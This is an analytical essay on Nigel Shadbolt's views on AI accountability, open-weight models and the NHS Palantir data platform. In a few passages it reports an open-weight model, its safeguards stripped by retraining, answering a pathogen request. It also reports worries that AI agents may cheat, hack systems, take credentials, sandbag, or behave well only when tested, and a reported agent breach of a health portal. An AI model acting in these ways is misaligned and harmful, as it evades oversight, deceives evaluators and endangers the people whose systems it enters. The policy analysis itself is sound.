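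If the system refuses a woman a loan, she will want to know why, and the general description won't explain it. The lender could rerun her application with small changes and find that she would have got the loan if her debt payments had been £90 a month lower. That would be useful to her and give away no secrets, but it wouldn't explain how the model combined her details. Shadbolt allowed for this kind of explanation when he said that the explanations experts give "are not one kind of thing", but his proposal requires less than his remark about despair implied, because outside tests and descriptions can show that a black box behaves acceptably without revealing how it works.

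Hall said more directly that regulation couldn't wait for research on explainable AI, though she wanted more of it. She said auditors would therefore need ways to check systems that nobody can explain, such as by simulating them in different settings. That seems the more realistic starting point for a loan system.

### Judging a machine as if it were a person

In their book *As If Human*, Shadbolt and Roger Hampson want people to judge the output of complex algorithms "as if they embodied moral agency", according to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas. They don't think machines have moral agency, and they think AI is nothing like a human being and won't match human thinking any time soon. They propose the test as a way to keep someone accountable. The Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2024) lists questions the test raises, such as whether a decision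 about justice, finance or health is proportionate, equitable, transparent and accountable.

The test works well for the lender. Most people would object to a loan officer who marked women down for taking maternity leave, and wouldn't accept "that's how I reach my decisions" as a defence. Under the test, they should object just as much when software does it. Applying the test requires no new ethical theory, and existing discrimination law gives courts much of what they would need.

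A critic could reply that the human standard is too lenient about explanations. Hall told the MPs that people can't always explain their decisions either, and repeated another witness's remark that the brain is the ultimate black box. If society tolerates a loan officer's hunch, judging software as if it were human might excuse unexplained decisions by software too. That could do more harm, because a bad officer affects a few hundred applicants, while a flawed model can make the same mistake with every applicant in the country.

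The same critic might worry that talk of a machine's moral agency could help the company that built it avoid blame, since a model can't lose its job as an officer can. The seven "proverbs" that close the book partly address this. They include the principles that AI should be accountable to humans and that people have a right to be judged by humans if they wish. That right protects people more strongly than the as-if test, but it would cost a lender much more to provide.

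### Open models and university computers

Outsiders can test a model more easily when they have access to it. In his answer about trade secrets, Shadbolt said that open-source code had driven much of the development of AI. He called Hugging Face, which collects models and makes them available, one of the most successful companies in the field.

He was describing how the field had grown, and no MP asked him whether a company should publish a model that might help someone build a weapon. Open-source code also differs from an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. An open-weight model is already trained, while much of the open-source code is general-purpose software for building models, which does little until somebody spends a lot of money training one.

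Shadbolt was more definite about computing power. He told the MPs that university researchers risked falling behind because nobody organised their access to it very systematically, and that Britain had to guarantee that access for the long term. Hall and Adrian Joseph of BT wanted sovereign capability mainly so that Britain would have its own large language models and not depend on American or Chinese ones. Shadbolt agreed that Britain should be able to compete in hardware and software, but he also wanted sovereign capability because university groups must be able to "kick the tyres" on AI systems as hard as the companies' own researchers do.

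More computers would help them only partly. A university with enough computers can download an open-weight model, examine its parameters, retrain it and see what changes. With a closed model, it can only send in questions and study the answers, unless the owner allows more. This is a serious argument for open weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes it, but also warns that the dangers of open-weight models may become clear only after a major misuse.

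The evidence on misuse has become more worrying since Shadbolt spoke. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can bypass its safeguards by retraining it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an article in Tech Policy Press, says this sometimes takes minutes. It describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who used a Chinese open-weight model whose guardrails had been removed. He told it he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, which shows that the developer's safeguards no longer offered protection, though not that the answer would have worked.

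In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put these models less than a year behind the leading closed models. If that is still true, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will probably appear in one that is free to download within about a year.

Harms-based regulation is particularly hard to apply to open-weight models. The police can prosecute someone who misuses a model, if they can find him, but no regulator can withdraw the model once its weights are public. That is a good reason to check a model before its weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* proposes roughly this, with more openness for models that have passed a rigorous risk assessment. A British rule would have limited reach, though, because most of the leading developers, open and closed, are in the United States and China, as the business committee notes.

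Commercial interests affect this debate as well. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic didn't sign, as Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt. Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, says it doesn't want a ban, but Masnick thinks the restrictions it prefers would have much the same effect.

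In his evidence, Shadbolt supported open code and independent testing. He didn't say whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models, and the case for caution about doing so is much stronger now than it was then.

### The risks he described in October 2026

Shadbolt gave his most recent detailed account of AI risk in an interview with Xinhua, China's state news agency, at a conference in the Netherlands. *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert* (Shao, 2026) quotes him directly in places but paraphrases some of the most interesting claims.

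In the quotations, Shadbolt first names "the misuse of AI by humans", including cyber-attacks, fraud and biological weapons. His second worry is that systems may pursue the goals people give them in ways their developers had not anticipated, and could "cheat, hack into systems or obtain credentials". Shao, the reporter, adds the example of an OpenAI agent that reportedly breached a portal linked to Australia's health system, but nothing in the article shows that Shadbolt mentioned it.

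The third worry, that people might find advanced AI hard to control, appears only in Shao's words. Shao also paraphrases Shadbolt as saying that he is not mainly concerned with existential risk from a hypothetical superintelligence, but wants researchers to keep studying systems that develop more capable versions of themselves. In Shao's account, he thinks technical safeguards and regulation are necessary but may not be enough, and that developers should build values into AI. Shadbolt's own words on this are mostly questions. He asks "What values do we put into the system?" and how anyone can be confident that a model won't start "cheating, lying or pretending to be less capable than it is". He would "like to believe" that different societies could agree on some shared values. The comparison with Confucian thought is also paraphrased, and a Chinese state agency had its own reasons to include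 it.

His emphasis seems to have shifted. In the Royal Academy of Engineering interview he said his fears were about "bad actors", because "it is people at the end of the day who use these technologies", and he complained that "doom-mongering" distracted from managing AI in the present. By October 2026 he was also worried about what the systems themselves might do.

A harms-based approach suits misuse fairly well, since fraud and hacking are already crimes, though punishment after a biological attack would come too late. It suits unexpected behaviour less well. A company might give an agent a lawful task, and the agent might break into someone else's computer to finish it. A rule about permitted uses would not address this. If a system escapes control while its developer is testing it, the harm could come before anyone outside the company has used it. The business committee lists weak controls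 on training and internal use as a separate gap for British law to fill. Any rule about the values a developer must build in would regulate the technology itself, which a harms-based approach is meant to avoid.

Shadbolt's worry about models that pretend to be less capable also raises a problem for his 2023 proposal on benchmarks. The hypothetical lender's system cannot detect that a regulator is testing it, so its results on the 10,000 cases are a fair guide to how it will treat similar applicants. An advanced agent that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

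## Public trust and the dispute over the NHS data platform

On 16 June 2026, Shadbolt gave MPs his views on the NHS Federated Data Platform, software that the American company Palantir supplies to the health service in England. Hospitals use it mainly to manage waiting lists, beds and operating theatres. The platform is a hard test of his ideas about data because the NHS is joining up some of the country's most sensitive records with help from a company that many campaigners and MPs want to remove. The Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the hearing.

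NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group of companies led by Palantir. The first term began in March 2024 and lasts three years, with options to extend it to seven, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026). The "break clause" that MPs often mention is the option to stop after those three years, in March 2027, although an MP's question in the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS* (2026) gives the date as 15 February. Most sources put the contract's value at up to £330 million over the full seven years, but the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley put it at "approaching £500 million" in a debate in April (Hansard, 2026).

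The government decided to let Palantir keep its work on the NHS data platform for two more years, to March 2029, while the NHS holds a new tender. James Frith, a health minister, announced the decision in Parliament on 16 November 2026, according to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*.

### How the platform joins records

A hospital may keep its waiting list in one system and its beds and theatre bookings in others. The platform connects to these systems and shows staff the information in a single view, without copying everything into one central database. Each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) has its own version and controls the data in it. NHS England runs a national version for planning, and Powell says that names and NHS numbers are removed before local data reaches it.

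The canonical data model is the NHS's common format for data such as dates and the names of operations. Suppose a patient cancels a knee operation and a manager wants to offer the slot to whoever has waited longest. One system records the date as 03/04/2026 and the operation as "TKR", while another records them as 2026-04-03 and "total knee replacement". The common format lets a computer recognise that the two entries describe the same operation. Shadbolt told MPs that a common format might sound "very appealing" but could be "quite tricky to do".

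Palantir's ontology is a map of terms and the relationships between them. It can record that a patient occupies a bed, that the bed belongs to a ward and that an operation needs a theatre. The software can then work out that the next patient on the list can have Thursday's operating slot only if a bed will be free that night. Shadbolt said that an ontology of this kind was "not a unique piece of IP", because alternatives and agreed medical standards exist.

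Shadbolt didn't think anyone could "reasonably be against the notion of a federated platform", but he had doubts about competition. Palantir's system includes a "solution exchange", where other companies' applications could in principle run. He wanted to know whether a rival with, say, a better tool for managing cancer patients could get in and show how well it worked, and said this was "not the situation we have at the moment".

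### What the NHS would keep if it changed supplier

Shadbolt advised the committee to ensure that the canonical data model contained none of the supplier's intellectual property, and to get warranties saying so. Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England official in charge of the platform, later told the MPs that the NHS owned both the model and the intellectual property, and could transfer them. Earlier in that hearing, Wrigley had told Gill, the minister responsible, that all the "know-how" belonged to Palantir and that the two sides would share most of what they had developed. Wrigley said he had been reading the contract for a long time. The table shows what would probably happen to each part.

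| Part of the system | After a change of supplier |
| --- | --- |
| Patient records in hospitals' own systems | The NHS keeps them |
| Canonical data model | The NHS keeps it, if it is as free of Palantir's property as officials say |
| Tools made for the NHS on the platform | The NHS says it owns the designs, but may have to rebuild any that rely on Palantir's software |
| Ontology and descriptions of how staff work | Ownership is less clear, and the new supplier has to map them into its own system |
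| Palantir's software | The NHS loses it when it stops paying |
| Palantir's know-how | Palantir keeps it, on Wrigley's reading |

In the example, the hospital would still have every knee patient's record in the common format, but it would lose the screen that matched patients to free slots until the new supplier rebuilt it. Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, compared this to moving to a different bank vault and leaving behind tools you had used without fully understanding them. He agreed that the hospitals most at risk of supplier lock-in were those that had very little before the platform arrived.

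Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, said such transitions usually take between one and three years. The NHS would have to stop developing the old platform so that the new one could catch up, and patients would wait longer for improvements. The original procurement alone took more than 15 months.

Shadbolt's parting advice was that the canonical data model should be "genuinely clean, open and maintained". That would make leaving the current supplier easier, but most of the delay would come from rebuilding tools and workflows. He seemed aware of this, because he also said that the supplier would have gained "a huge amount of insight" into how the NHS works and that taxpayers, who had paid for it, should capture some of that value. This second demand is harder to meet. One way would be a contract that requires the supplier to document each workflow in an open format as it builds it,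 since a company about to lose the work has little reason to document it well.

### Whether Britain could have replaced Palantir by 2027

The Labour MP Ben Coleman asked Shadbolt how confident he was, on a scale of one to ten, that British companies could take over if the government decided in December to end the contract. Shadbolt gave no number but said "fully sovereign is a stretch". He later said nothing suggested Britain lacked the talent to build an equivalent, but he had doubts about the time it would take, because several companies would have to form a consortium and the NHS would have to run a procurement that suited them.

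Hennessy was more optimistic. He said it was not too late to replace Palantir by March 2027, as long as the NHS was clear about what it wanted and didn't insist on buying everything from one company.

By November, a government review had concluded that switching within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). Coleman had warned in June that waiting until December would leave too little time, so the government's timing caused some of the difficulty. The campaign group Foxglove, which opposes Palantir's role in the NHS, also disputed the deadline. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, says the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If so, the government could have ended the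 contract without having a replacement ready. But 24 months is not long for a procurement followed by a transition that could take years.

The new timetable has the same problem. Frith said that the formal procurement would start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). It would therefore finish between January and the middle of 2029, but the extension runs out in March of that year. That leaves at most three months to move more than a hundred trusts to a new system, so even if Palantir loses the procurement, it will probably still be doing some of the work after March.

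Frith promised that the tender would focus on open standards and interoperability, which is close to what Shadbolt asked for. He also wants more room for British technology. Foreign companies will be able to bid, but he didn't say whether Palantir would be one of them. In the meantime, every tool that a hospital adopts on the present platform makes it harder to leave. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) quotes an email from Palantir's chief lobbyist to MPs about using the time "to better position itself for future contracts".

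### The evidence that it helps patients

Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, told the committee that 139 trusts were using the platform and that it had helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures. She had visited two hospitals and seen staff use it to track which patients were ready for discharge. Bhayat said the NHS had used it to set up vaccination programmes within weeks. A previous minister had said the platform could deliver up to £2.4 billion of benefits over time.

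It is hard to tell how much of this the platform caused. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, told MPs that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Foxglove's *Our investigation shows a third of NHS trusts using Palantir’s FDP tools* (2026) makes the same complaint, using NHS data from freedom of information requests. Of the 41 trusts with the tool for scheduling operations, 13 had done a combined 9,073 fewer operations than in the same period before they adopted it. The national total had hidden this wide variation between trusts. But Foxglove's figures can't establish that the tool caused the declines, because they also lack a comparison with trusts that didn't have it.

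Two MPs at the hearing interpreted the same figure differently. Andrew George said that Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust, had cut its outpatient waiting lists by 84 per cent, while Coleman said the trust was getting 84 per cent of the platform's benefit. The figure comes from a Financial Times analysis of Foxglove's data. Digital Health's *FT analysis suggests FDP benefits are very uneven* reports that 16 trusts had flagged 217,846 patients for removal from outpatient lists, and that 84 per cent of them, about 183,000, were at Chelsea and Westminster. The figure is therefore one trust's share of one kind of benefit. Hennessy explained that patients may come off a list because they have died or already had treatment, so removing them doesn't necessarily mean that anyone else is seen sooner.

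In July the statistics regulator criticised how the NHS had presented its figures. BMJ Group's *Palantir* reports that NHS England's statistical teams had not cleared them before publication. According to a letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the Health Foundation, a research charity, then examined OPTICA, a discharge-planning tool on the platform, and found no measurable improvement at the trusts using it. In August, *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) reported contrary NHS data suggesting that Palantir's hospital tool had cut delays by as much as 28 per cent. That is the best result, and an average across all the trusts using the tool would be more informative.

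In February 2026 NHS England commissioned Imperial College London to evaluate the platform independently, with the final report due in 2029. Ministers therefore extended the contract without the report, and they may choose the next supplier before they have read it. Bhayat said that NHS England had planned the evaluation from the start and hadn't assumed an extension. Scobie suspected that awarding the evaluation had simply taken too long.

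### What Greater Manchester built

Critics of the contract often point to Greater Manchester. Its integrated care board, the body that plans and pays for local health services, has its own platform, built with parts from different suppliers. Hennessy said it could do anything Palantir's system does for a board and was more useful because it also included GP and adult social care records. Shadbolt called Manchester "proof of what you can do", though he noted that its technology was not all British.

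But the board and the hospitals do different work. Gill said that Greater Manchester's hospitals use the Palantir platform even though the board doesn't, and Bhayat said that all of them use its tool for organising diagnostic tests. Hennessy, who runs the system he was praising, himself distinguished between planning care for a population and running a hospital day to day. Manchester is good evidence that a public body can assemble a planning platform without Palantir, but weaker evidence that a hospital could quickly replace Palantir's scheduling tools.

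Wrigley said that systems like Manchester's already cover at least 30 per cent of the population, a figure that Hennessy declined to confirm. Thompson replied that most hospitals have nothing as good as the Palantir platform, and took the number of trusts signing up as evidence that they wanted it. The sign-ups are doubtful evidence of that, because planning guidance from October 2025 said trusts "should" sign up. Bhayat told MPs that NHS England had since clarified that the guidance was not an order and that trusts with better local tools could keep them.

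### Designing against misuse

Wrigley asked whether the platform sounded trustworthy. Shadbolt replied that the ODI believes in designing data systems to "prevent future misuse or abuse", and that "it is not enough to rely on intent or goodwill".

A health minister might sincerely promise that immigration officers will never search hospital records, but a later government may not keep that promise. If the system Whitehall can search contains no names or addresses, a successor who wants to break the promise has to rebuild the system first, which takes time and is harder to do quietly. Misuse is still possible, because the people in charge can change the design.

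Shadbolt referred to a 2021 Open Data Institute report, *How do data institutions facilitate safe access to sensitive data*, which has 18 mechanisms for controlling access. It sorts them by who gets access, what data they see, how they see it and what they may use it for. The UK Data Service, for example, made researchers take a safety course that ended with a compulsory test. The SAIL Databank sent applications to an independent panel that included members of the public. The vehicle licensing agency gave companies the make and model of each car with only part of a postcode, mostly for advertising, and gave its full set of 47 details only to companies that check vehicles for the public. On its coronavirus dashboard, NHS Digital replaced counts below three with "<3", because a small number in a small area could identify someone.

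Most organisations combine several of these mechanisms. In 2021, UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data for research, checked that each applicant was a genuine researcher, then examined the proposed study, charged a fee and required a signed agreement. It sent potentially contentious studies to an extra committee. The more sensitive the data, the less an organisation should rely on a contract alone, because it has few ways to control what someone does with a file after they have downloaded it.

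This applies to the Palantir platform, where engineers' access to data is in dispute. Before data reaches the national version, it passes through an intermediate system where, according to Wrigley, it can still identify patients. Citing the Financial Times, he said that NHS England had stopped requiring permission for each project and had given engineers, including Palantir's, general administrative access. The National Data Guardian, the independent official who advises on the use of health data, had not known about the change.

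Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026) reports that Gill apologised but said the error was in the paperwork. The official risk assessment had mentioned only NHS staff, although contractors also had access. She said all access had a legitimate purpose, was limited in time and could be audited. Bhayat added that outside contractors had to renew their access every three months, and that a separate team within NHS England did the auditing.

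Time limits and logs are the kind of mechanism Shadbolt was recommending. But the document meant to explain them was wrong, and the organisation that made the mistake also audits itself. Patients can't inspect the system, so even a good design will reassure them only if someone they trust has checked it. SAIL's panel at least brought in outsiders before anyone got the data.

### A higher bar for research

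Shadbolt was stricter about using patient records for research. He praised OpenSAFELY, a project by the Oxford doctor and researcher Ben Goldacre that links English patient records on a very large scale to study patterns of disease.

OpenSAFELY is a trusted research environment, a secure system in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data without taking the records away. To find out whether people with asthma are more likely to develop another illness, for example, a researcher writes the analysis using made-up records. The software then runs it on the real records where they are stored. The researcher never browses anyone's record, but gets back a table of results. The table is first checked for small numbers that could identify a patient. The project also publishes the code, so outsiders can see what people have done with the data.

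When Wrigley asked whether the Palantir platform was designed to supply research data, Shadbolt said he would want "much stronger stipulations" before treating such a platform as a trusted research environment. He called that "a very high bar indeed" and wanted the data under very strong sovereign control. Wrigley took this as a no, but Shadbolt said only that "you would want to assure that".

The difference is justified because a nurse who opens a record is normally treating that patient, who expects her to read it, while a researcher may need linked records on millions of people who have never heard of the study. Linking records also makes people easier to identify. Someone who knows a neighbour's age and the month of her operation might find her in a linked dataset even without her name. Shadbolt still wants the two kinds of system to work together eventually, because he thinks linked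 patient records could be extraordinarily valuable.

### Whether good design can overcome distrust of the supplier

Gill's main answer to critics was that the NHS controls the data and decides who uses it, and that this is what the public cares about. Layla Moran, the committee's chair, told her that "the problem here is the supplier". Gill replied that the NHS couldn't choose suppliers based on political preference. In July the committee urged the government to find an alternative by the spring, in the "interest of public confidence", according to Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*.

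Some people distrust Palantir because they fear that it will see or misuse their records. Shadbolt's approach can do a lot to address that fear, provided that independent people check the controls. Others object to the company's other work and its founders' politics. Hegarty cites its support for American immigration agents and for the Israeli military in Gaza, and its co-founder Peter Thiel's statement that freedom and democracy are incompatible. Access controls can't resolve that objection, because people who hold it don't want the NHS to pay Palantir even if every record is safe.

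When Moran suggested that an alternative to Palantir might be slightly slower and more expensive and would need a policy decision, Shadbolt agreed, citing "issues that amount to trust in platforms". He didn't tell the MPs that Palantir should go. He has also said that people who distrust some public institutions may still trust a library or the BBC. Both remarks imply that it matters who runs a system as well as how they design it.

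The government's own officials seem to have reached a similar view. The Labour MP Jen Craft told the hearing that, according to the Guardian, officials had warned the previous Health Secretary that Palantir's public profile would probably make it harder to expand the platform and to include GP records. Bhayat accepted that part of the population had feelings about the supplier. Moran said some staff were refusing to use the platform because of Palantir. Gill denied this and pointed to the number of trusts that had signed up. But a trust can sign up while some of its doctors object, so that number is weak evidence of how staff or patients feel.

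Greater Manchester's experience suggests that the timing of public engagement matters. Hennessy said his team had spent a lot of time earning public support for connecting GP records, and that it honours the wishes of patients who opt out. Scobie credited the national programme with more public engagement than earlier NHS data projects, but said Palantir's military work made trust even more important.

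Craft also asked whether Palantir's involvement in the planned single patient record, a separate project, could lead many more people to opt out. Nobody at the hearing estimated how many. If large numbers did, and they came disproportionately from groups that already distrust the state, the remaining records would underrepresent those groups. Planners and researchers would then have the same problem as the car designers in Shadbolt's crash-test example, whose data left out women.
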